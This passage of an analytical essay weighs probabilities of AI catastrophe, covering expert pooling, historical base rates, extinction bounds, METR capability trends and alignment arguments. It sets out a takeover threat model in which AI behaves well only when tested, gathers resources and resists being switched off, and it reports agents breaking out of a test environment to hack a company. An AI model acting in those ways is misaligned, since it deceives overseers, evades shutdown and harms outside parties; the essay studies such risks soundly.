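Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), thinks it reasonable for people new to the subject to defer to those they respect, but favours giving Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field and one of its most pessimistic members, less weight than more cautious researchers. Another researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to make his estimates less extreme and then give his underlying view substantial weight. Either approach can easily leave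 a person's probability of catastrophe above 1 percent. In a weighted average, a 5 percent weight on an estimate of 95 percent contributes about 4.8 percentage points, and a 20 percent weight on an estimate reduced to 30 percent contributes 6.

### Pulling pessimists down

The same reasoning applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. If someone at 99 percent gives a 10 percent weight to people at 0.12 percent, linear pooling lowers their probability to 89 percent, just under a ceiling of 90 percent. Geometric pooling lowers it only to 97 percent. To get down to 90 percent, they would have to give the sceptics a weight of about 9 percent under linear pooling or 21 percent under geometric pooling.

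A pessimist can refuse to give weight to optimists' probabilities for the same reasons a sceptic might discount pessimists', by saying that the other side has not studied the problem or has a motive to be cheerful, since many optimists work for companies that sell AI. Anyone who accepts these excuses from pessimists has to consider equivalent ones from sceptics. Anyone who insists that sceptics use linear pooling and give the worried a 10 percent weight can't reasonably exempt near-certain pessimists from giving weight to other people's probabilities.

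If every informed minority must get a 10 percent weight, the resulting floor is higher than most defenders of a 1 percent floor want. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe are also an informed minority. A sceptic at 0.12 percent who gave a 10 percent weight to people at 99 percent would have to move up to 10 percent, and a floor at that level would make the typical AI researcher's estimate of about 5 percent unreasonably low. To avoid this, defenders of the 1 percent floor must accept that a reasonable person can give some well-informed people very little weight. They then need a reason why that person can't also give very little weight to people at 10 or 20 percent.

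## Base rates from past inventions, species and extinctions

A person can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe from how often comparable things have ended in disaster, rather than from other people's opinions. The comparable past cases are called a reference class, and the share of them that ended in disaster is the base rate. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. With AI, the hard part is deciding which past cases are comparable.

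*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, written by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff in 2023, uses each of several reference classes to estimate either the chance of human extinction or the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would come to control. Depending on how he combines the classes, the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and AI's share of resources ranges from 5 to 60 percent. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise. His estimates assume that someone builds superhuman AI, so a 50 percent chance of that happening would halve the extinction figures.

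These are his main results for extinction within fifty years. The averages give more weight to the entries he found more informative.

| Reference class | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species that met a more capable one | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
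| Product defects | nearly 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes together | | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The linear and geometric averages in the bottom row differ by a factor of more than 100, and the choice between them determines whether the result is above or below 1 percent. The two methods also give different results when used to pool people's estimates.

### Known threats and displaced species

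People have argued that many things besides AI could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff gathered estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, keeping only those with some basis in data. The highest estimate, which extrapolates from the death tolls of past biological attacks, is 0.056 percent over fifty years. Most are far lower, because extinction is hard to bring about. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

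Freitas-Groff expects the base rate from this class to be too low for AI, because an AI system with goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. He also thinks the rate could be too high, because the threats on the list have been through some scientific scrutiny, whereas the case for extinction by AI consists mostly of arguments.

The second class comes from a comparison that writers on AI often make between humans facing superhuman AI and other animals facing humans. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) and two-thirds of the genera (groups of closely related species) died out after humans arrived. Losses were heaviest where humans appeared suddenly, at 62 to 80 percent in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia.

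The megafauna extinctions alone would suggest a risk of 50 percent or more. Freitas-Groff also averaged humans with other intelligent species. There are eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average per species is an eighth of 50 percent, or 6.25 percent. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.11 percent. He also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores had no effect.

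Whether to lower the figure by averaging in the other apes depends on what made humans so destructive. If it was being the most capable species on Earth, superhuman AI would share that feature and the other apes are irrelevant. If intelligence by itself does not usually give a species power over others, they belong in the average. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Humans are certainly an outlier. The usual claim is that they have raised extinction rates to between 100 and 1,000 times the natural level. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) found evidence that the natural level is lower than biologists had assumed, which would make the human effect even larger.

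Humans also took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. Freitas-Groff gives half his weight to the assumption that AI would move no faster, in which case the human cases imply zero risk within fifty years. He gives the other half to the assumption that the amount of thinking done is what matters, and that within fifty years AI would do as much thinking as humans had done by the time they wiped out the megafauna.

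### A formula for events that have never happened

Perhaps the most natural reference class for AI is inventions that might have seemed able to destroy humanity. None has done so, which makes the observed frequency zero. This doesn't show that the next one carries no risk, just as two heads in a row don't show that a coin can't land tails. The standard solution is to start with a probability distribution over possible levels of risk and update it on the record of past inventions.

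Let *p* be the unknown chance that a threatening invention wipes out humanity. One common starting point, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, gives each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(−0.5) × (1 − *p*)^(−0.5). This favours values near 0 and near 1. If *p* is the chance of disaster each time, the probability that *n* inventions in a row turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the two expressions gives the updated weights:

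*p*^(−0.5) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 0.5)

This is a Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5) distribution. The average of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the chance that the next invention is fatal is:

0.5 / (0.5 + *n* + 0.5) = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The first column of results below uses this formula. The second starts from a uniform distribution, in which all values of *p* are equally likely, and gives 1/(*n* + 2). The third uses a starting distribution that evidence shifts as easily as the first column's, but with an average of 1 percent instead of 50 percent.

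| Harmless inventions so far | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Uniform | Starting average of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 49 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 91 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a 1 percent floor holds only if there have been at most 49 threatening inventions. Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could tell a story that ended in something like extinction. Grouping them into distinct categories gave about 10, for a risk of 4.5 percent within ten years of the invention. Counting each invention separately gave about 91 and a risk of 0.5 percent. He also worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and applied that share to the past. This gave about 7 inventions and a risk of 5.9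 percent.

The same history therefore supports estimates both above and below 1 percent, depending on which inventions count as threatening. The estimate falls as the list expands from technologies that scientists seriously feared, such as nuclear weapons, to everything that a nervous observer might have feared at the time. It is also too early to call some of these inventions harmless, as nuclear weapons could still kill everyone.

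The starting distribution matters as much as the count. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts the chance that the first threatening invention exterminates humanity at 50 percent, which hardly anyone would accept. A person who starts at an average of 1 percent is down to 0.09 percent after ten harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff himself suggests treating the formula's result as an upper bound, because it leaves out everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

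The formula also gives very different outcomes the same probability. No invention has caused a mass-death catastrophe either, so after ten inventions that outcome also gets 4.5 percent, though it is surely much more likely than extinction. Choosing a separate starting distribution for each outcome would fix this, but then the answer would depend much more on that choice than on history.

The record of past inventions also suggests a rough ceiling on the risk from a new one. If each of ten inventions had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. With 91 inventions, a 4.9 percent risk from each gives the same chance of survival. Freitas-Groff regards such figures as clear upper bounds on the risk from a typical threatening invention. A pessimist can accept these bounds but argue that AI is not typical, because no earlier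 invention could make its own plans or improve as quickly.

### Defective products and shares of the economy

AI is also a product, and manufacturers often sell products with serious faults. Of the car models Freitas-Groff examined, 58.5 percent had a recall within fifty years, and 8.2 percent had one for a defect that could kill. Regulators or makers withdrew 1.35 percent of new drugs in the United States over safety, and 32 percent had some safety problem after reaching the market. But he roughly estimates that a car owner's chance of dying because of a defective part is only about 4 in 100 million.

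These numbers differ so much because they measure different things, and it is unclear which is the right one for AI. The recall rates are relevant if any serious fault in a superhuman system would be catastrophic, but the death rates are closer if the fault also has to be lethal. Recalls also depend on the maker being able to take the product back, which might not be possible with a system that resists. Freitas-Groff considers this class one of the least informative. For extinction, he rates only the record of accidents with existing AI systems lower, because it has so few deaths that none of the distributions he tried fitted the data.

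His figures for AI's share of resources are much higher than those for extinction, which surprised him. Humans use about half of the world's land, government spending in the United States equals 44 percent of national output, and simple extrapolations of automation give AI between 34 and 69 percent of the economy within fifty years. He calls the outcome takeover, but it is much broader than AI takeover, since AI systems could run a third of the economy on behalf of their owners. A floor of 5 percent on AI's share of resources would therefore not imply any minimum probability that humans lose control.

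### What 200,000 years of survival show

Some people doubt high estimates of extinction risk because humanity has lasted so long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate limits on the risk from natural causes. If the chance of extinction is a constant *μ* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Humanity would have had about a one in ten chance of lasting that long at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance at 1 in 14,000. The annual natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

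An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to less than 0.1 percent over the 74 years to 2100. Other evidence is consistent with this bound. Typical mammal species have at most about a 2 in a million chance of going extinct each year, and other human species lasted a median of at least 620,000 years.

These bounds may suffer from survivorship bias, because only a species that has survived can date its own fossils. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the same gap in the argument about particle colliders. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the effect of this bias. Suppose that species like ours typically die out within 1,000 years, and that the ability to do science usually takes a million years to emerge. A few lucky species would still become scientists, but they would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on a history of about 1,000 years. Humans look back on a much longer history, which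 is evidence that the risk was low. If a single chance step turned early humans into observers, the bias weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, no matter how long that step usually takes.

The bias becomes severe only if observers need a nearly fixed period of around 200,000 years to develop and can't arrive early. Every species of observers would then have a long history, so the length of ours wouldn't be evidence of a low extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing seems to have been flexible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

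By similar reasoning, the record of past inventions is still some evidence about risk. Every list of threatening inventions shows a perfect safety record, because nobody could draw one up if an invention had killed everyone. But if each invention carried a 50 percent risk, most of the people who ever drew up such a list would have only one or two items on it, so a long list is evidence of a lower risk. This doesn't apply to any inventions, such as writing, that people need in order to make lists.

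This evidence does not put a ceiling on the danger from AI, because the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and superhuman AI did not exist during that time. New technology can easily create risks above the natural level. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. By his estimate, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound on natural risk. At most, humanity's long survival shows that humans are hard to wipe out by accident. They are numerous, eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, and these traits all protect a species from extinction.

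### Is this century special?

Many accounts of AI catastrophe imply that the next few decades will settle humanity's whole future. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is very unlikely before anyone looks at the evidence. He considers the claim that people alive now are among the million most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to spread through the galaxy. The argument has three steps:

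1. Before considering anything specific, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. The chance of being among the *m* most influential people out of *n* is then *m*/*n*.
2. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the top million is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.
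3. Raising one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A well-run medical trial with a barely significant result has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call 100 decisive. The case for AI risk consists of informal arguments, so it can't be nearly strong enough.

MacAskill adds that the claim is fishy as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, probably nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history is more likely to have made a mistake in their reasoning than to be right.

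*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) applied an earlier version of the argument to centuries. MacAskill started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He then guessed that at least one century in a hundred would have looked decisive to the people living in it, citing the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars. The fact that the present looks decisive therefore multiplies the odds by at most 100, which raises 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said it felt "very made-up".

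Toby Ord replied in a comment that the result depends mostly on the starting probability, and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. An event such as extinction can happen only once, so if it comes early it can't come later, and earlier centuries should get more of the probability. Ord preferred the formula for events that have never happened. Humanity has lived through about 2,000 centuries without a decisive event, which gives a chance of 0.5/2,001, or 1 in 4,002, for the next century. He thought it better still to measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 1 in 40.

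The choice matters enormously once the evidence comes in. This is what a likelihood ratio of 100 does to each starting point:

| Starting probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 4,002 (Ord, counting centuries) | 2.4% |
| 1 in 40 (Ord, counting lives) | 72% |

These probabilities include decisive events that turn out well, so they are not probabilities of catastrophe. MacAskill also gave Ord a good reply, that the formula's result depends heavily on when the count begins. Before any specific evidence is considered, the chance for the next century is 14 percent if the count begins with the industrial revolution, about 250 years ago, but minute if it begins with the first mammals.

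In another reply to MacAskill, *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that MacAskill's claim requires a vast future. If AI kills everyone in 2060, that future never happens and the claim is false. The claim can therefore be extremely improbable even if extinction this century has a probability of 50 percent.

Mogensen also shows how to set the starting probability that this century is the most influential of those that remain when *N*, the number of centuries still to come including this one, is uncertain. The correct probability is the average value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the average value of *N*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that *N* is a million. The average of 1/*N* is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or just over 10 percent, because the last century is automatically the most influential of those that remain.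 Dividing 1 by the average of *N*, which is about 900,000, would give a probability of only about 1 in 900,000.

Mogensen is right about the mathematics, and the low starting probability does not show that extinction is improbable. But the 10 percent in the example is an assumption, so his reply does not establish a floor either. MacAskill's argument still has some force against people who think that AI could easily destroy humanity this century but that survivors would then be safe for billions of years. People who expect the danger to continue have little reason to believe in a vast future, so they can ignore the argument.

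### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and sceptics often treat fears about AI as the latest example. In the 2019 essay, MacAskill listed technologies whose dangers he thinks people exaggerated, such as trains, bicycles, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He called these cases anecdotes and said he would love to see a thorough study of how often people overreact to new technology and how often they underreact. Without such a study, the list is hard to use as evidence, because people also underreacted to some technologies, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

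*On AI Doom* accepts the principle behind this objection, that if every generation had expected armageddon and given good reasons, it would be rational to pay little attention when the present one does. But it disputes that this happened, and dates the first scientifically serious fears of human extinction to the invention of nuclear weapons.

The estimate from the zero-event formula depends heavily on which warnings are counted. If there have been five serious warnings of extinction and all have been wrong, the chance that the next is right is 0.5/6, or 8.3 percent. If a thousand failed religious prophecies belong in the same class, the chance falls to 0.05 percent. Most prophecies rested on scripture or revelation, so their failure is weak evidence about an argument from computer science. The class is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction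 of extinction. Some warnings also turn out wrong because people act on them.

Still, the history is a good reason not to give much weight to a warning alone. If people sound the alarm about every deadly technology and one in ten harmless ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise a starting probability of 0.1 percent to about 1 percent.

### Reference-class tennis

There are so many reference classes to choose from that two people can argue for a long time without either changing their mind. A sceptic says that AI is an invention and that inventions have never killed everyone. A pessimist answers that AI is a more capable species, and cites the extinction of the mammoths. The sceptic then brings up failed prophecies. Forecasters call this reference-class tennis, and complain that it leaves people relying on the intuitions they started with.

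Freitas-Groff takes the complaint seriously but thinks the exercise is still worthwhile, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and the list at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given number. For example, only the fate of the megafauna produces an extinction risk well above 50 percent without treating events as minor as a product recall like extinctions.

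Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that even surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to usable reference classes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples, and that people have had to compare it with cases such as animal extinctions. A contributor to the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* goes further and argues that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would lack the data to settle on one probability.

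Base rates do not establish a floor of 1 percent. The known extinction threats average 0.005 percent, and the record of inventions implies less than 1 percent if one counts more than 49 inventions. Using Freitas-Groff's averages, someone who relies only on known threats and displaced species must give the species about 15 percent of the weight to reach 1 percent. A reasonable person could give them less, perhaps because humans, unlike mammoths, can negotiate, hide and fight back with weapons. Base rates also count against extremely low figures. Even the known threats average about 1 in 19,000 over fifty years, so someone who puts extinction by AI at one in a billion needs a specific reason to think AI is much safer than a typical known threat.

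No class reaches 90 percent. The highest figure is 80 percent, at the top of the range for megafauna in the Americas and Australia. Someone who knew nothing about AI except these frequencies would have no good reason to be nearly certain of extinction. But people who are nearly certain say they know more than this, and a base rate is only a starting point. Someone who starts at 4 percent needs evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of about 460 to reach 95 percent, or evidence that favours survival by a factor of about 42 to fall to 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks the megafauna are the right comparison and starts at 67 percent needs a factor of only about 9 to reach 95 percent.

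## Fast capability gains and the lack of a proven way to align AI

People who think past inventions are a poor guide to AI usually give two reasons. AI is improving unusually fast, and nobody has demonstrated a way to align a system much more capable than its makers. These reasons bear on different parts of a simple product:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(arrival) × P(catastrophe given arrival)

Arrival means that someone builds AI far beyond human ability by 2100. The catastrophe can be any outcome, as long as both sides of the equation use the same one. The figures below are for existential catastrophe. The product leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause, such as the slow build-up of harms that Kasirzadeh describes. Including them can only raise the total, so a floor would still hold, but a ceiling might be too low.

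Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 80 percent stays below a total of 1 percent only if they put the risk given arrival below 1.25 percent. Other values work as follows:

| Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival that brings the total to 1% | Risk given arrival that brings the total to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | impossible |
| 50% | 2% | impossible |
| 80% | 1.25% | impossible |
| 95% | 1.05% | 94.7% |
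| 100% | 1% | 90% |

As the last column shows, anyone who thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that nobody builds such AI this century can't put the probability of catastrophe by this route above a 90 percent ceiling.

Evidence of fast progress mainly raises the probability that superhuman AI will arrive. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise a 50 percent chance of arrival to 90 percent, which multiplies the total probability of catastrophe by only 1.8. For someone who started at 1 percent, the same evidence would raise the chance of arrival to 8.3 percent and multiply the total by 8.3. But even if arrival were certain, a person who put the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 0.5 percent would have a total of only 0.5 percent. Trends alone therefore can't establish a floor of 1 percent.

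Fast capability gains could also raise the probability of catastrophe less directly, by leaving less time to prepare. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought mass death five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that advanced AI will arrive and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, which gives a total risk of 0.5 percent. If new evidence of rapid progress raises the chance of arrival to 90 percent and also doubles the risk given arrival, the total becomes 1.8 percent. But the doubling depends on a belief about how well society copes with rapid change, which a chart of AI progress doesn't show.

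### Task lengths and indexes

The most widely shared measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them to find out how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

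METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new results, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), a model had already been measured at about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that measurement was 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

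METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newer models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

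Outsiders have tested how far the trend depends on METR's choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including tasks at which people failed. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

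Most of these doubts matter little for a forecast that runs to 2100. A time horizon of 12 hours has to double 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That takes two and a half years if horizons double every four months and just over four years if they double every seven. Even if they double every two years, it takes only about 15 years. If the starting horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter, the date shifts by about five months with a four-month doubling time.

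Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more damaging objection that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times those that OpenAI observed on its own internal work, and 41 times those at Google. If the gap stayed that size, AI would only reach a given horizon on real work about 20 months later than benchmarks suggest, assuming horizons double every four months. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because horizons on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide even to the direction of real ability, but four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether it will.

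Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress became 90 percent faster from April 2024. At this pace, tests soon become too easy. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI.

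### Mathematics and AI research

Results in mathematics are harder to dismiss as an artefact of benchmarks, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade, so AI was not just good at finding counterexamples. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

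These results rule out one argument for a very low chance of arrival, which is that AI can only recombine what people already know. They don't show whether AI will become equally strong at tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Developers can train a model on a million mathematical problems and automatically reward each correct answer, but they have no such signal for choosing a research direction or running a government. Someone who thinks AI needs this kind of judgment to far exceed human ability can accept AI's achievements in mathematics and still doubt that arrival is close.

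AI's contribution to AI research matters because each improvement in AI could speed up the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that a team spent at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main numbers.

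Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace falls to 1.4 times the old one when METR includes other companies' models, and that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, the central estimate implies that Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

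The finding surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, and argues that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI with little human help, may be less than a year away.

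But faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where the rest of a researcher's work is a strict bottleneck. If half of the work is writing code and AI makes that half instantaneous, the other half takes as long as before, so output can at most double. An elevenfold speedup in coding would multiply output by 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/11), or about 1.8. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over choosing what to build and judging whether it worked, the kinds of task on which METR found it weakest.

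### Why the trends might stop

Some causes of the recent acceleration may be temporary. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that a jump in results early in 2026 might reflect an unusually large increase in computing power that companies can't keep repeating. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, at first used only a small share of developers' computing budgets, so it could grow very quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. The essay still gave a median of three years to human-level AI.

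Present methods may also fail to produce the ability to improve by learning from one's own attempts, which people use in almost every job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, in which models seemed to struggle to do this. The result gives some support to the AI researcher who raised the same problem against Chappell's argument.

Politics could also slow AI development. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was unimpressed and summed up their policy as "don't speed up a lot". A ten-year pause would hardly change the chance that advanced AI arrives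 by 2100, but it could do much more to lower the risk of catastrophe after arrival, because researchers would have ten more years to work on alignment.

Two founders of DeepMind expect human-level AI soon. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Neither forecast covers AI far beyond human ability, which may take much longer. Both men have spent their careers trying to build the technology, so they know things outsiders don't, but they may have too much faith in it.

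In 2023, someone relying on the later of the two dates for full automation in Grace and colleagues' survey, 2116, could reasonably have put the chance of arrival this century below 50 percent. Much of what has happened since suggests a higher chance. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe given arrival at 10 percent has to put the chance of arrival below 10 percent to stay under a 1 percent floor. That requires believing progress will very probably stall soon and stay stalled for most of the 74 years to 2100. No bottleneck in the current evidence is known to last that long.

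People who want to keep their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe this century below 1 percent have a stronger case if they argue that AI far beyond human ability would probably be safe.

### From "unsolved" to "risky"

People who think AI far more capable than humans would be dangerous often begin with how AI is trained. Developers reward a system for what it does, and have no reliable way to choose or inspect the aims behind its behaviour. A system that behaves well only because it expects to be tested may pass the same tests as one that shares the developers' aims. If the system is far more capable than people, nobody can count on correcting it later. Many aims would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Those who hold this view conclude that humanity will probably lose control unless someone finds a method that works on the first such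 system. Bensinger and colleagues reason in roughly this way.

The argument also relies on an ordinary standard of engineering, that the burden of proving whether a bridge is safe falls on its builder and not on pedestrians. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in a video quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the leading companies are "racing each other, kind of blindfolded". In another video, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

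As a reason for caution, the bridge comparison is very strong. As a source of a probability it has a gap, which appears if one splits the risk given arrival in two:

P(catastrophe given arrival) = P(unsolved) × P(catastrophe given unsolved) + P(solved) × P(catastrophe given solved)

Alignment counts as "solved" if a reliable method exists by the time of arrival. The lack of one in December 2026 is a good reason to think there may be none at arrival, especially if arrival comes soon. How likely catastrophe is without one is a separate question. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of arrival at 80 percent, the chance that alignment is still unsolved then at 60 percent, and the risk if it is solved at zero. The sceptic can keep the total below 1 percent by putting the risk in the unsolved case below about 2.1 percent. To rule that out, a defender of the floor has to argue that unproven methods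 would fail disastrously more than one time in 48.

The lack of a proven way to align AI is by itself only weak evidence of danger, because we would probably lack one at this stage even if AI turned out to be safe. If no proven method would exist yet in 100 percent of futures that end badly and 90 percent of those that end well, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which raises a 2 percent risk to only 2.2 percent. The lack would be strong evidence only if a proven method would very likely exist by now in futures where AI turns out to be safe.

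The lack of a proven way to align AI is not very surprising given the history of medicine. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, decades before anyone knew what caused infectious disease. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how they work. Both became acceptably safe as doctors gained experience with them, without anything like a proof of safety.

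Defenders of the argument reasonably answer that most such technologies became safe because people survived the failures and learned from them. Steam boilers burst for decades while engineers worked out how to build them safely, but nobody would get to study an AI takeover and try again. This would settle the matter if no smaller failures came first, but AI systems are already failing in ways that people survive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Jerusalem Post reports that public alarm has grown sharply since then and that the balance between safety and progress has become a global political issue.

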